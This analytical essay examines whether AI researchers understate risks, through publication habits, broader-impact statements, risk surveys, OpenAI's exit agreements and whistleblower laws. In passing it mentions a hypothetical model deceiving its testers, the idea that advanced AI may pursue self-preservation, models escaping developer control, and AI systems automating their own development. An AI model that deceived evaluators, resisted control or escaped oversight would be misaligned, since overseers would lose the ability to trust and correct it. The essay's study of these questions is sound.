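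Newer models still have this weakness. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse on long Tower of Hanoi answers, even though the researchers gave models the method and shuffled the disks' labels to prevent memorised solutions. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that on a different task, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each solved 3 of 100 hard problems unaided. When they could write and run code, Sol solved 50 of 50 and Opus solved 49 of 50.

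Apple's description of models working without help has therefore held up fairly well, except on River Crossing. But it was a poor guide to what AI systems can do in practice, because people give them tools. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose, comparing themselves to a teacher who wants students to solve integrals by hand. That makes sense for studying reasoning, but someone planning a cyberattack would let the model use a computer. Their paper satisfied Bowman's rule, since it named recent models and used puzzles that nobody had designed to trick them. The rule might also need to cover whether the problems had solutions and whether the models could use tools.

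### Harm in highly cited papers

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Of these, 98 did not mention any possible negative effect, one mentioned a possible harm without discussing it, and one discussed a possible harm. Even papers about identifying people in images, swapping faces or generating video did not mention surveillance or deceptive videos.

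The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. Two people independently coded 40% of the papers and largely agreed about which ones discussed harm. The count is probably sound, but the researchers chose influential papers, because those shape the field, rather than a random sample.

Most of the papers said just as little about the good their work might do. Although 96 papers promoted their methods' performance, 68 mentioned no social need. A typical author wrote for other specialists about accuracy and speed, with limited space, and may never have considered adding a paragraph about society. But this habit does not fully explain why 32 papers mentioned a social need and only 2 mentioned a possible harm.

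That imbalance could come from a wish to impress reviewers or from a sincere belief that the harms were remote. The papers don't show which, and none of the authors explained the omission. A 2008 paper on a faster optimisation method may have had no foreseeable harm to report, but it is harder to believe that nobody working on face-swapping had thought of a misuse.

### What authors wrote when they had to

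In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible negative consequences. The statement did not count towards the page limit, so lack of space was no longer a reason to leave out possible harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Only 10% of the papers opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable", and 80% of the statements contained the word "negative" or a synonym.

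Researchers' beliefs are unlikely to have changed much within a year or two, so the rule probably accounts for most of the increase in papers that mention drawbacks. The comparison is rough, since Birhane and colleagues read only highly cited papers, and an author can use a word like "negative" without describing a serious harm. Still, many authors could evidently name a drawback when asked.

The median broader impact statement was 138 words, and in a separate survey just under half of the authors said they had spent less than an hour on theirs. Ashurst and colleagues also found more positive words than negative ones, an average of 4.6 per statement against 3.6. They suggest that researchers may have an incentive to discuss minor risks, or risks that do not threaten their own interests. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that some authors confused the statement with the sections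 of grant applications where applicants advertise the benefits of their work.

The opt-outs mostly fit a sincere belief that harm was remote. A quarter of the theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of those on applications, and NeurIPS had said that very theoretical work could do so. The computer vision statements are harder to explain this way. The field includes the technology behind facial surveillance, but its statements averaged 166 words, slightly below the conference average. Statements on language averaged 223 words, even without the longest one.

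Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read a sample of the statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. According to a summary by Ashurst and colleagues, 24% of the 300 statements in the sample mentioned bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy and 6% effects on jobs. Human extinction is not among the themes they list, but few of the papers would have had a natural place for it.

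In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed negative impacts. At first, this discussion counted towards the page limit, although the conference allowed an extra page. More recent instructions, reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), require the checklist and exempt it from the limit, but answering "No" is generally not grounds for rejection. The guidance in *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) adds that many papers will be foundational research and authors should point out any direct path to a harmful application.

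An author can satisfy these rules with one sentence. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "No" and explains that its introduction covered positive impacts but no negative ones. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) justifies its answer by stating that the work has no societal impact, in the exact words the guidelines use to define "N/A". Its authors could presumably have claimed a benefit, since the study concerns extreme events. They were probably filling in a form quickly rather than concealing a danger.

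Such answers seem to be common at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology with a similar checklist. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines 1,809 checklists from the conference's 2025 main track and finds that over half of authors disregarded the question about potential risks. They complied more often with questions about reproducibility. They apparently knew that the conference would publish their answers and didn't expect this to embarrass them much. The contrast with the 10% who opted out in 2020 suggests that researchers say more about harm when they have to write a paragraph than when they can tick a box, though the two conferences attract different people.

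### Which harms newer papers mention

Papers about AI safety have since become much more common, and the field as a whole is no longer silent about danger. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290), overtaking papers on AI ethics.

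Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Silva, who argues that safety research neglects racism, found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. But the gap between 11% and 78% exists partly because Silva defined ethics papers as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, and safety papers as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. An abstract about stopping a model from giving dangerous instructions may not mention the victims, because its readers already know why the problem matters.

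Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords in papers from leading conferences and in technical documents from seven AI developers. They classified about 12% of the 2025 papers as safety papers, nearly twice Silva's figure, partly because their definition included topics such as factual errors and hate speech. Of roughly 18,000 papers that year, 10 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found two papers about addiction to AI and none about people losing skills by relying on it.

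The companies neglected the same subjects in their documents, which fits a commercial explanation, since a company has little reason to study whether its customers use its product too much. But Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest that researchers choose harms that are easy to measure. A toxic sentence is visible immediately, while a decline in someone's critical thinking might take months to detect. They acknowledge that they based their list of reasons largely on their own perceptions. They did not count papers on loss of control, so their results don't show whether companies avoid that subject.

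Both studies used short texts, so they could easily miss a warning in a paper's final section. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it missed values that authors expressed subtly. Reading every paper would be more accurate, but six people took more than a year to study 100 papers.

### Industry money

Companies pay for much of this research, so their interests could explain what it leaves out. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) cites their finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Abdalla and Abdalla call this a conflict of interest regardless of anyone's intentions. They think it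 helps explain why so much research on fairness looks for technical solutions to social problems.

They defined ties broadly. For computer science faculty, they counted any funding from, or employment by, a large technology company at any point in a career. A professor who worked at Google for a year a decade ago would count, although Google may have no influence over them now. Because these ties are so common, there are also few researchers without them to serve as a comparison group.

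Machine learning papers seem to have rarely discussed harm even before companies became so prominent in the field. In the sample that Birhane and colleagues read, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. If company money were the main cause of silence about harm, the older papers should have discussed harm more often, but only two papers in the whole sample mentioned it. This is a limited test, and companies may have helped to preserve the habit as the technology grew more powerful and there was more to warn about.

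The 2020 impact statements don't show company researchers avoiding the subject either. Papers written entirely by company employees opted out 7% of the time (only eight papers), compared with 11% for papers written entirely by academics. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. But these numbers only measure willingness to write something, and a company can influence which harms its researchers discuss, for instance by reviewing papers before publication.

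Industry influence can also spread through citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more and are more insular. If they are cited more, any sample of highly cited papers, including the one Birhane and colleagues studied, will contain a larger share of industry-funded work than the field as a whole. Researchers who model their work on famous papers may then copy those papers' omissions, even if they have no ties to a company.

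Better evidence would come from comparing what the same researchers write about similar systems before and after they accept company money. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists as future work the simpler step of checking whether the values in abstracts correlate with funding. The direction of any bias is not obvious in advance. Apple helped to fund Bowman's warning against understating what AI can do, and three years after its publication Apple researchers produced the most disputed example of such understatement.

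## What researchers say when surveyed about risk

Researchers who never mention catastrophe in their papers often give it a substantial probability when asked in confidence. But the two best-known survey results seem to contradict each other. In one, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while in the other only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

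### A 5% chance of extinction

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022 it emailed a random half of the recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 of them (17%) took part. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal and tried to reach everyone who had published there the year before. About 18,500 emails arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. AI Impacts offered $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes, because a trial had shown that more people responded when they were paid.

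*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a question put to every respondent. They were asked to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in all three surveys. In 2023 the mean was 9%, and 58% of respondents gave that outcome at least 5%. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019 and got a median of 2% for the worst.

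In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A researcher who tells a newspaper that AI will probably benefit humanity may therefore be giving an honest opinion without mentioning that they also see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Worry about the worst outcome fell between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and large numbers of people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. The cascade model predicts roughly this pattern, in which many people begin to speak publicly without any rise in private worry across the field. But the signatories may not have been the same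 people who took the surveys, and some of them may have changed their minds. The 2022 average may also have been too high, because more than a quarter of that year's respondents didn't finish the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

In 2023, 70% of respondents also thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A researcher who holds both views could leave the problem out of every paper without hiding a concern about it.

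### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, chose not to ask for predictions. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. Their list was broader than AI Impacts' and included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They offered no payment. Of those invited, 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or about 4%.

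The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 written answers. The survey team sorted each answer by hand into up to three of about 50 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%.

The 3% might have been higher if the answers had been sorted differently. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment" was another with 1.0%. A fear that AI would make high-stakes decisions against human interests would probably have been counted in one of those. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers may belong to more than one. But combining related categories would also raise the figures for other worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

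O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. But it doesn't contradict the 5%, because their respondents gave a ranking and AI Impacts' respondents gave a probability. Everyone who took AI Impacts' survey could have given the answers they did and still fallen outside the 3%.

AI Impacts' own respondents also put other worries ahead of a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals, which ranked seventh of eleven scenarios in the group's 2023 survey. Respondents rated how much concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

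The two figures are still somewhat hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 400 million deaths, and it is hard to imagine misinformation doing that much damage. Anyone who ranked worries by expected harm would put extinction first at 5%, and probably at 1% too. So most researchers either don't rank their worries that way or don't hold the 5% very firmly.

Both are probably true. People tend to worry about things they expect to see, and only 10.3% of AI Impacts' respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This matters for reticence because someone who estimated 5% on the spot has much less to conceal than someone who reached the same number after years of thought.

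### How much the wording changes

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. The table compares two of these questions with questions from other surveys. One is the 2022 survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, in which 327 people took part out of a target population of 6,323. Another is a 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI, according to Axios.

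| Survey | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors* | Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | Long run | Median 5% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors* | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because people cannot control AI | No date | Median 10% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors* | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | Median 5% |
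| Michael and colleagues | Catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% agree it is plausible |
| MIT and Queensland, in Axios | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI's dangerous capabilities | By 2030 | 12% |

The third of AI Impacts' direct questions asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, without specifying a date, and the median answer was 5%. The median for extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI was 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes and so can't be more likely than all of them combined.

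The difference between the two medians probably comes from chance and round-number answers. Different people answered the two questions, and 51% gave a probability of at least 10% for loss of control, compared with 47% for AI in general, a gap small enough to be chance. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift around the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%. Reporting such a move as a doubling of researchers' fears would be badly wrong.

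Other changes in wording have much larger effects. AI Impacts asked some people in which year a milestone would become 50% likely, and others how likely it would be by a given year. The first group expected machines to match people at every task in 17 years, and the second group expected it in 34. Respondents also thought machines would be able to do every task by 2047 but every job not until 2116, although a job is more or less a collection of tasks.

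In the most extreme case, Ezra Karger and colleagues found that showing college graduates with no special expertise examples of the odds of rare events lowered their estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that AI researchers might be harder to sway because they are used to numbers, but that is a guess. Asking for a percentage may also discourage answers like 0.01%. Karger and colleagues also asked specialists for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record.

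The 12% in the newest study is less alarming than it looks beside these numbers, because the study's threshold is far below extinction. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. The researchers also gave a 12% chance to catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons, but the two figures shouldn't be added because a pathogen designed with AI could count toward both. Their estimates assume that people try to reduce the risks, and without such efforts the chances exceed 20%. Axios does not report how the study recruited its researchers or how many declined. If the study mostly invited people who already work on AI risk, high numbers would be unsurprising.

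Estimates also depend on how fast people expect AI to improve. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts thought a global catastrophe involving AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population was about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Two researchers could therefore give estimates of 2% and 10% and disagree only about the speed of progress. In the rapid case, the experts attributed roughly two thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before the death toll reached 10%.

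These problems make the exact medians unreliable, but it is still implausible that nearly all researchers think the risk is negligible, because majorities gave at least 5% on all four of AI Impacts' questions. However, a public statement that sounds milder than "5%" may be no milder than the answer the same person would have given to a slightly different question.

### Who chose to answer

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly focuses on AI as a threat to humanity. Some of the researchers Scientific American interviewed thought this funding might have influenced the survey questions. The suspicion is reasonable, but some of the specific complaints can be checked against the data.

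Thomas Dietterich objected to questions that told people to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. The direct questions about extinction contained no such assumption, and the answers to them were at least as high. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One version did name a cause, loss of control, and respondents did not give it a lower probability. Van Erven and Dietterich have a stronger objection, which is that respondents were speculating. Nobody had to show any reasoning, and Dietterich doubts that many of them analyzed the question carefully.

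Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers take the risk seriously. She also pointed to her article setting out the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences and that busy senior people like her tend to ignore such invitations. She was right about seniority. AI Impacts looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. This made little difference to the result, since 59% of these highly cited researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among respondents with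 at least 20 years in their field, so a sample with more of them would probably have been slightly less worried. AI Impacts has no similar evidence about researchers who publish only at ethics conferences.

The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about extinction. But it also linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what kind of questions to expect. On average, 96% of participants who saw a question answered it.

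Participation bias could seriously distort these results. If researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were twice as likely to respond as the rest, their true share of the field would be about 41%, rather than the 58% found in the survey. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 31%. In either case, a large minority of the field would still be worried.

The London survey may also be biased. Its response rate was lower, and people tired of hype had a good reason to take part. Hype was the greatest worry in 5.1% of answers, a larger share than existential risk. The researchers who ran the survey think the public debate overstates extreme threats. Asking an open question avoids steering respondents towards extinction as an answer, but it may favour topics that have been in the news.

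### Familiarity with the arguments

The 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that researchers who know less about AI safety tend to worry less. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals.

AI Impacts similarly found that people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for extinction, while those who had thought little gave 5%. The paper also reports a much larger difference on the long-run question, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second putting more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample, because they would mean that almost nobody in between put more than 10% on such an outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those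 who considered human-level AI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

These results don't show whether knowing more makes researchers worry or worrying leads them to learn more. That could be tested by giving a random half of the respondents the best arguments on both sides before asking everyone for a probability. But the results do suggest that some researchers don't discuss the risks because they don't know about them. Four in five of those experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, so they can't have been keeping quiet about it out of fear.

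### Companies and universities

If employers influenced researchers' views, or their willingness to admit them, researchers at companies and universities should answer differently. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, both groups gave extinction a median probability of 5%. Company researchers were slightly more hopeful about the best outcome, giving it a median probability of 12.75%, compared with 10% among university researchers.

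That is the best evidence so far that working in industry makes little difference, but people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Weighting their answers more heavily would change nothing, since the medians are the same. However, the employees who declined may have had different views. They may have been more worried and more nervous about admitting it, or they may have thought the subject was silly.

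O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities and research organisations to agree that the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of the other group, which may reflect what the companies do. However, these figures cover all kinds of companies, and most AI companies are far from the frontier.

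*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. They discussed whether AI systems could take over AI research and then improve themselves faster and faster. Twenty of the 25 called this possibility one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up every other danger and leave governments too little time to react.

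The 80% describes the people interviewed and is not an estimate for the whole field. The interviewers invited 182 people, many of whom had written about the subject or attended workshops on it. They found 10 of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. A training programme for AI safety research funded the project. One interviewee, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem.

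Within this small group, the company researchers took the possibility of explosive progress more seriously than the academics did. They also said their employers encouraged them to discuss it. One praised company leaders for raising these worries themselves. The pressure to stay quiet seemed greater in universities, where a PhD student said that someone who brought up such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

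Another interviewee said academics couldn't talk about the subject for fear of losing funding, but this person worked at a frontier company and was describing universities from outside, which makes the remark weaker evidence. The academics mostly described a culture of scepticism. One professor said that people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough. Decades of failed promises about AI have given academics good reasons for doubt, and some interviewees pointed out that companies gain from exaggerating what their systems will soon do.

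Selection could produce much of the divide even without pressure. Several company researchers said that "deep believers" leave universities to join the leading companies. People inside those companies also see new models before anyone else, so they may have better evidence of how fast AI is improving. Researchers who can discuss a danger freely with colleagues may still not be free to discuss it with journalists.

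### Private answers and public statements

Many of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed publish at NeurIPS and ICML. Birhane and colleagues found that influential papers from these conferences hardly ever mention harm. Researchers express far more worry in confidential survey answers than in their papers, but most papers have no natural place for views on extinction, so the gap is weak evidence that anyone is withholding concerns.

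Open letters make a fairer comparison because their purpose is to express a view. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned of a "real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

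Many company researchers thus put their names to much the same worry that 20 of the 25 interviewees had expressed anonymously less than a year earlier. The companies themselves often claim publicly to be on track to build AI that improves itself, as Field (2026) notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*.

It is harder to tell whether the signatories privately fear something worse. The statement contains no probability and does not mention extinction, so a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign it. Anyone drafting a letter for a thousand people also has a reason to choose words they can all accept, as the IPCC's panels did. And a list of signatures doesn't show how many employees read the letter and refused to sign.

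Researchers' views on slowing AI development may have moved beyond the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for the means to slow down. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 39% faster progress, and 27% the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. How much of the difference reflects a change in opinion depends on whom the newer survey reached and what choices it offered. If the letter's signatories resemble the researchers in the newer survey, many of them may want more than the letter requested.

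Some researchers are as blunt in public as survey respondents are. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which was an ordinary answer in AI Impacts' survey.

None of these surveys compares individuals' confidential answers with their own public statements. So although the surveys can show that a field is more worried than its publications suggest, they can't show that any particular person says less in public than they believe. Asking respondents for permission to link their answers to their names wouldn't solve this, because those whose answers differ from their public statements would refuse.

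A better design would tell a random half of the respondents that their answers would appear under their names, and tell the other half that their names would not appear. Any difference between the two groups would measure the effect of being identified. About 650 people answered each of two versions of AI Impacts' extinction question. With groups of that size, researchers could usually detect a gap of about eight percentage points in the share who put the probability of extinction at 10% or more. They would also have to count how many people dropped out on learning that their names would appear, since the most worried respondents might be the most likely to leave.

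## Silence inside AI companies: contracts, publication review and reports of fear

A contract is better evidence of pressure than a survey because anyone with a copy can read what it forbids without guessing at motives. The best-known example in AI is the paperwork OpenAI gave departing employees until May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity that "vested", or became their own, over several years. Under the exit documents, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a release within 60 days, though staff had tended to assume it was as safe as salary they had already received. The agreement they had to sign also barred them from criticising the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the ban would have lasted for life and covered criticism based entirely on public facts.

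In two cases the offer expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee got legal advice and refused to sign. OpenAI then warned him that he might be unable to take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI was private, those sales were the main way to turn equity into money, so excluding him could have made his stake nearly worthless even if he kept it.

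Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

More documents soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that they suggested Altman did know. His signature was on company papers from April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity, though this doesn't prove he had read the clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later stated in a court declaration described by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov made the declaration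 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also dropped the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it, but not those to whom it had made the same promise. OpenAI did not promise that critics could always take part in share sales, though it said former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change.

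In the decision model described earlier, a former employee with $2 million in vested equity would gain from speaking only if the credit for being right were worth more than $2 million. The clause could therefore have silenced people who were certain of a danger as easily as people who had doubts. But it bound only former employees and covered only criticism of OpenAI, so they could still say that AI in general was dangerous.

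### The right to warn

Twelve days after OpenAI changed its terms, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public did not, and had only weak obligations to tell governments. They said that confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

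The signatories asked companies to stop using contracts or equity to punish criticism about risk, and to let employees voice it publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wanted employees to have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If that process failed, they wanted companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public.

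Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI. Five of the seven former employees gave their names, and none of the four current employees did. If the five names had been distributed at random among the 11, the chance that all four current employees would be anonymous would have been only about 5%. This fits the prediction that people speak more openly when they have less to lose. But the group is tiny, and two former employees still chose anonymity after OpenAI had promised not to touch their equity.

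Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later. Signing may have become safer because so many others signed, as the cascade model predicts. The letter was also easier to sign, because its signatories made a request of the government, while the 2024 signatories accused their own employers of having strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

### Trade secrets, incidents and general danger

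An employee can be silent about very different things, such as how her company trains its models, an incident in which she saw one of them deceive its testers, or her belief that AI could cause human extinction.

A company's training method is a trade secret, and keeping quiet about it need not conceal any danger. LawAI argues that companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, because a law that protected every disclosure would let a company acquire competitors' secrets by hiring their staff. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments copy it.

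The deception is harder to deal with because it is both confidential and evidence of a risk. If she describes it publicly, her employer may sue. If she says only that she is worried, nobody outside the company can check whether she has good reason to be. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* repeats the remark by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 2024 signatories, to the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first. A reader can't tell from those words alone what Kokotajlo had seen.

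Her belief about extinction does not depend on confidential information, so an ordinary nondisclosure agreement does not stop her from expressing it. A promise not to criticise the company might, and so might fear of what her manager would think. Silence about general danger is therefore the best sign of reticence, but the public probably loses more information when employees stay silent about incidents. Over a thousand employees have now signed a general warning, while the public still learns the details of incidents mainly when companies choose to publish them or somebody leaks them.

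Since 2016, an exception in American trade secret law has let whistleblowers reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. LawAI gives the example of a model that, after a little manipulation, provides extremely effective help with making biological weapons. If the company releases it anyway and breaks no law, the exception does not cover a safety tester who reveals trade secrets to warn the government. California's general whistleblower law did not protect such a tester from being fired either.

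### What the law protects

California has since closed part of that gap, and the European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to AI. By the summer of 2026, the US Congress had considered a national law but had not passed it.

| Law | Status | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act |
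| EU AI Act | Whistleblower protection due to apply from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Still a bill in July 2026 | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, or substantial dangers the company has not dealt with properly | Congress, regulators, law enforcement, or managers and colleagues with power to act |

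SB 53 would probably protect LawAI's safety tester. Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer of frontier models may not use a contract to prevent such a report or punish the employee who makes it. An employee who sues need only show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

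The definitions are narrow. According to FindLaw, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, nor would more deaths spread over many incidents. An employee may find it hard to judge whether an unprecedented danger would meet this test.

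It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for the risk of serious incidents. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few people on the safety team. The provisions mostly exclude contractors, though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A supporter of broader protection told San Francisco Public Press that legislators had "winnowed down" the provisions to certain people and certain threats.

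The maximum state fine for punishing a whistleblower is $10,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer under SB 53, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more than the fine.

A less noticed part of SB 53 may matter more for detecting understatement. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Any employee, not just those on safety teams, can report such a statement to the authorities as a violation. An employee who thinks a published safety report understates a model's risks therefore has a protected way to report it.

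The EU's AI Act extends the existing EU whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this protection. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the EU launched a secure tool for such reports in late 2025. The directive also protects some people who speak publicly, for instance when the authorities have not acted on a report or the danger to the public is imminent.

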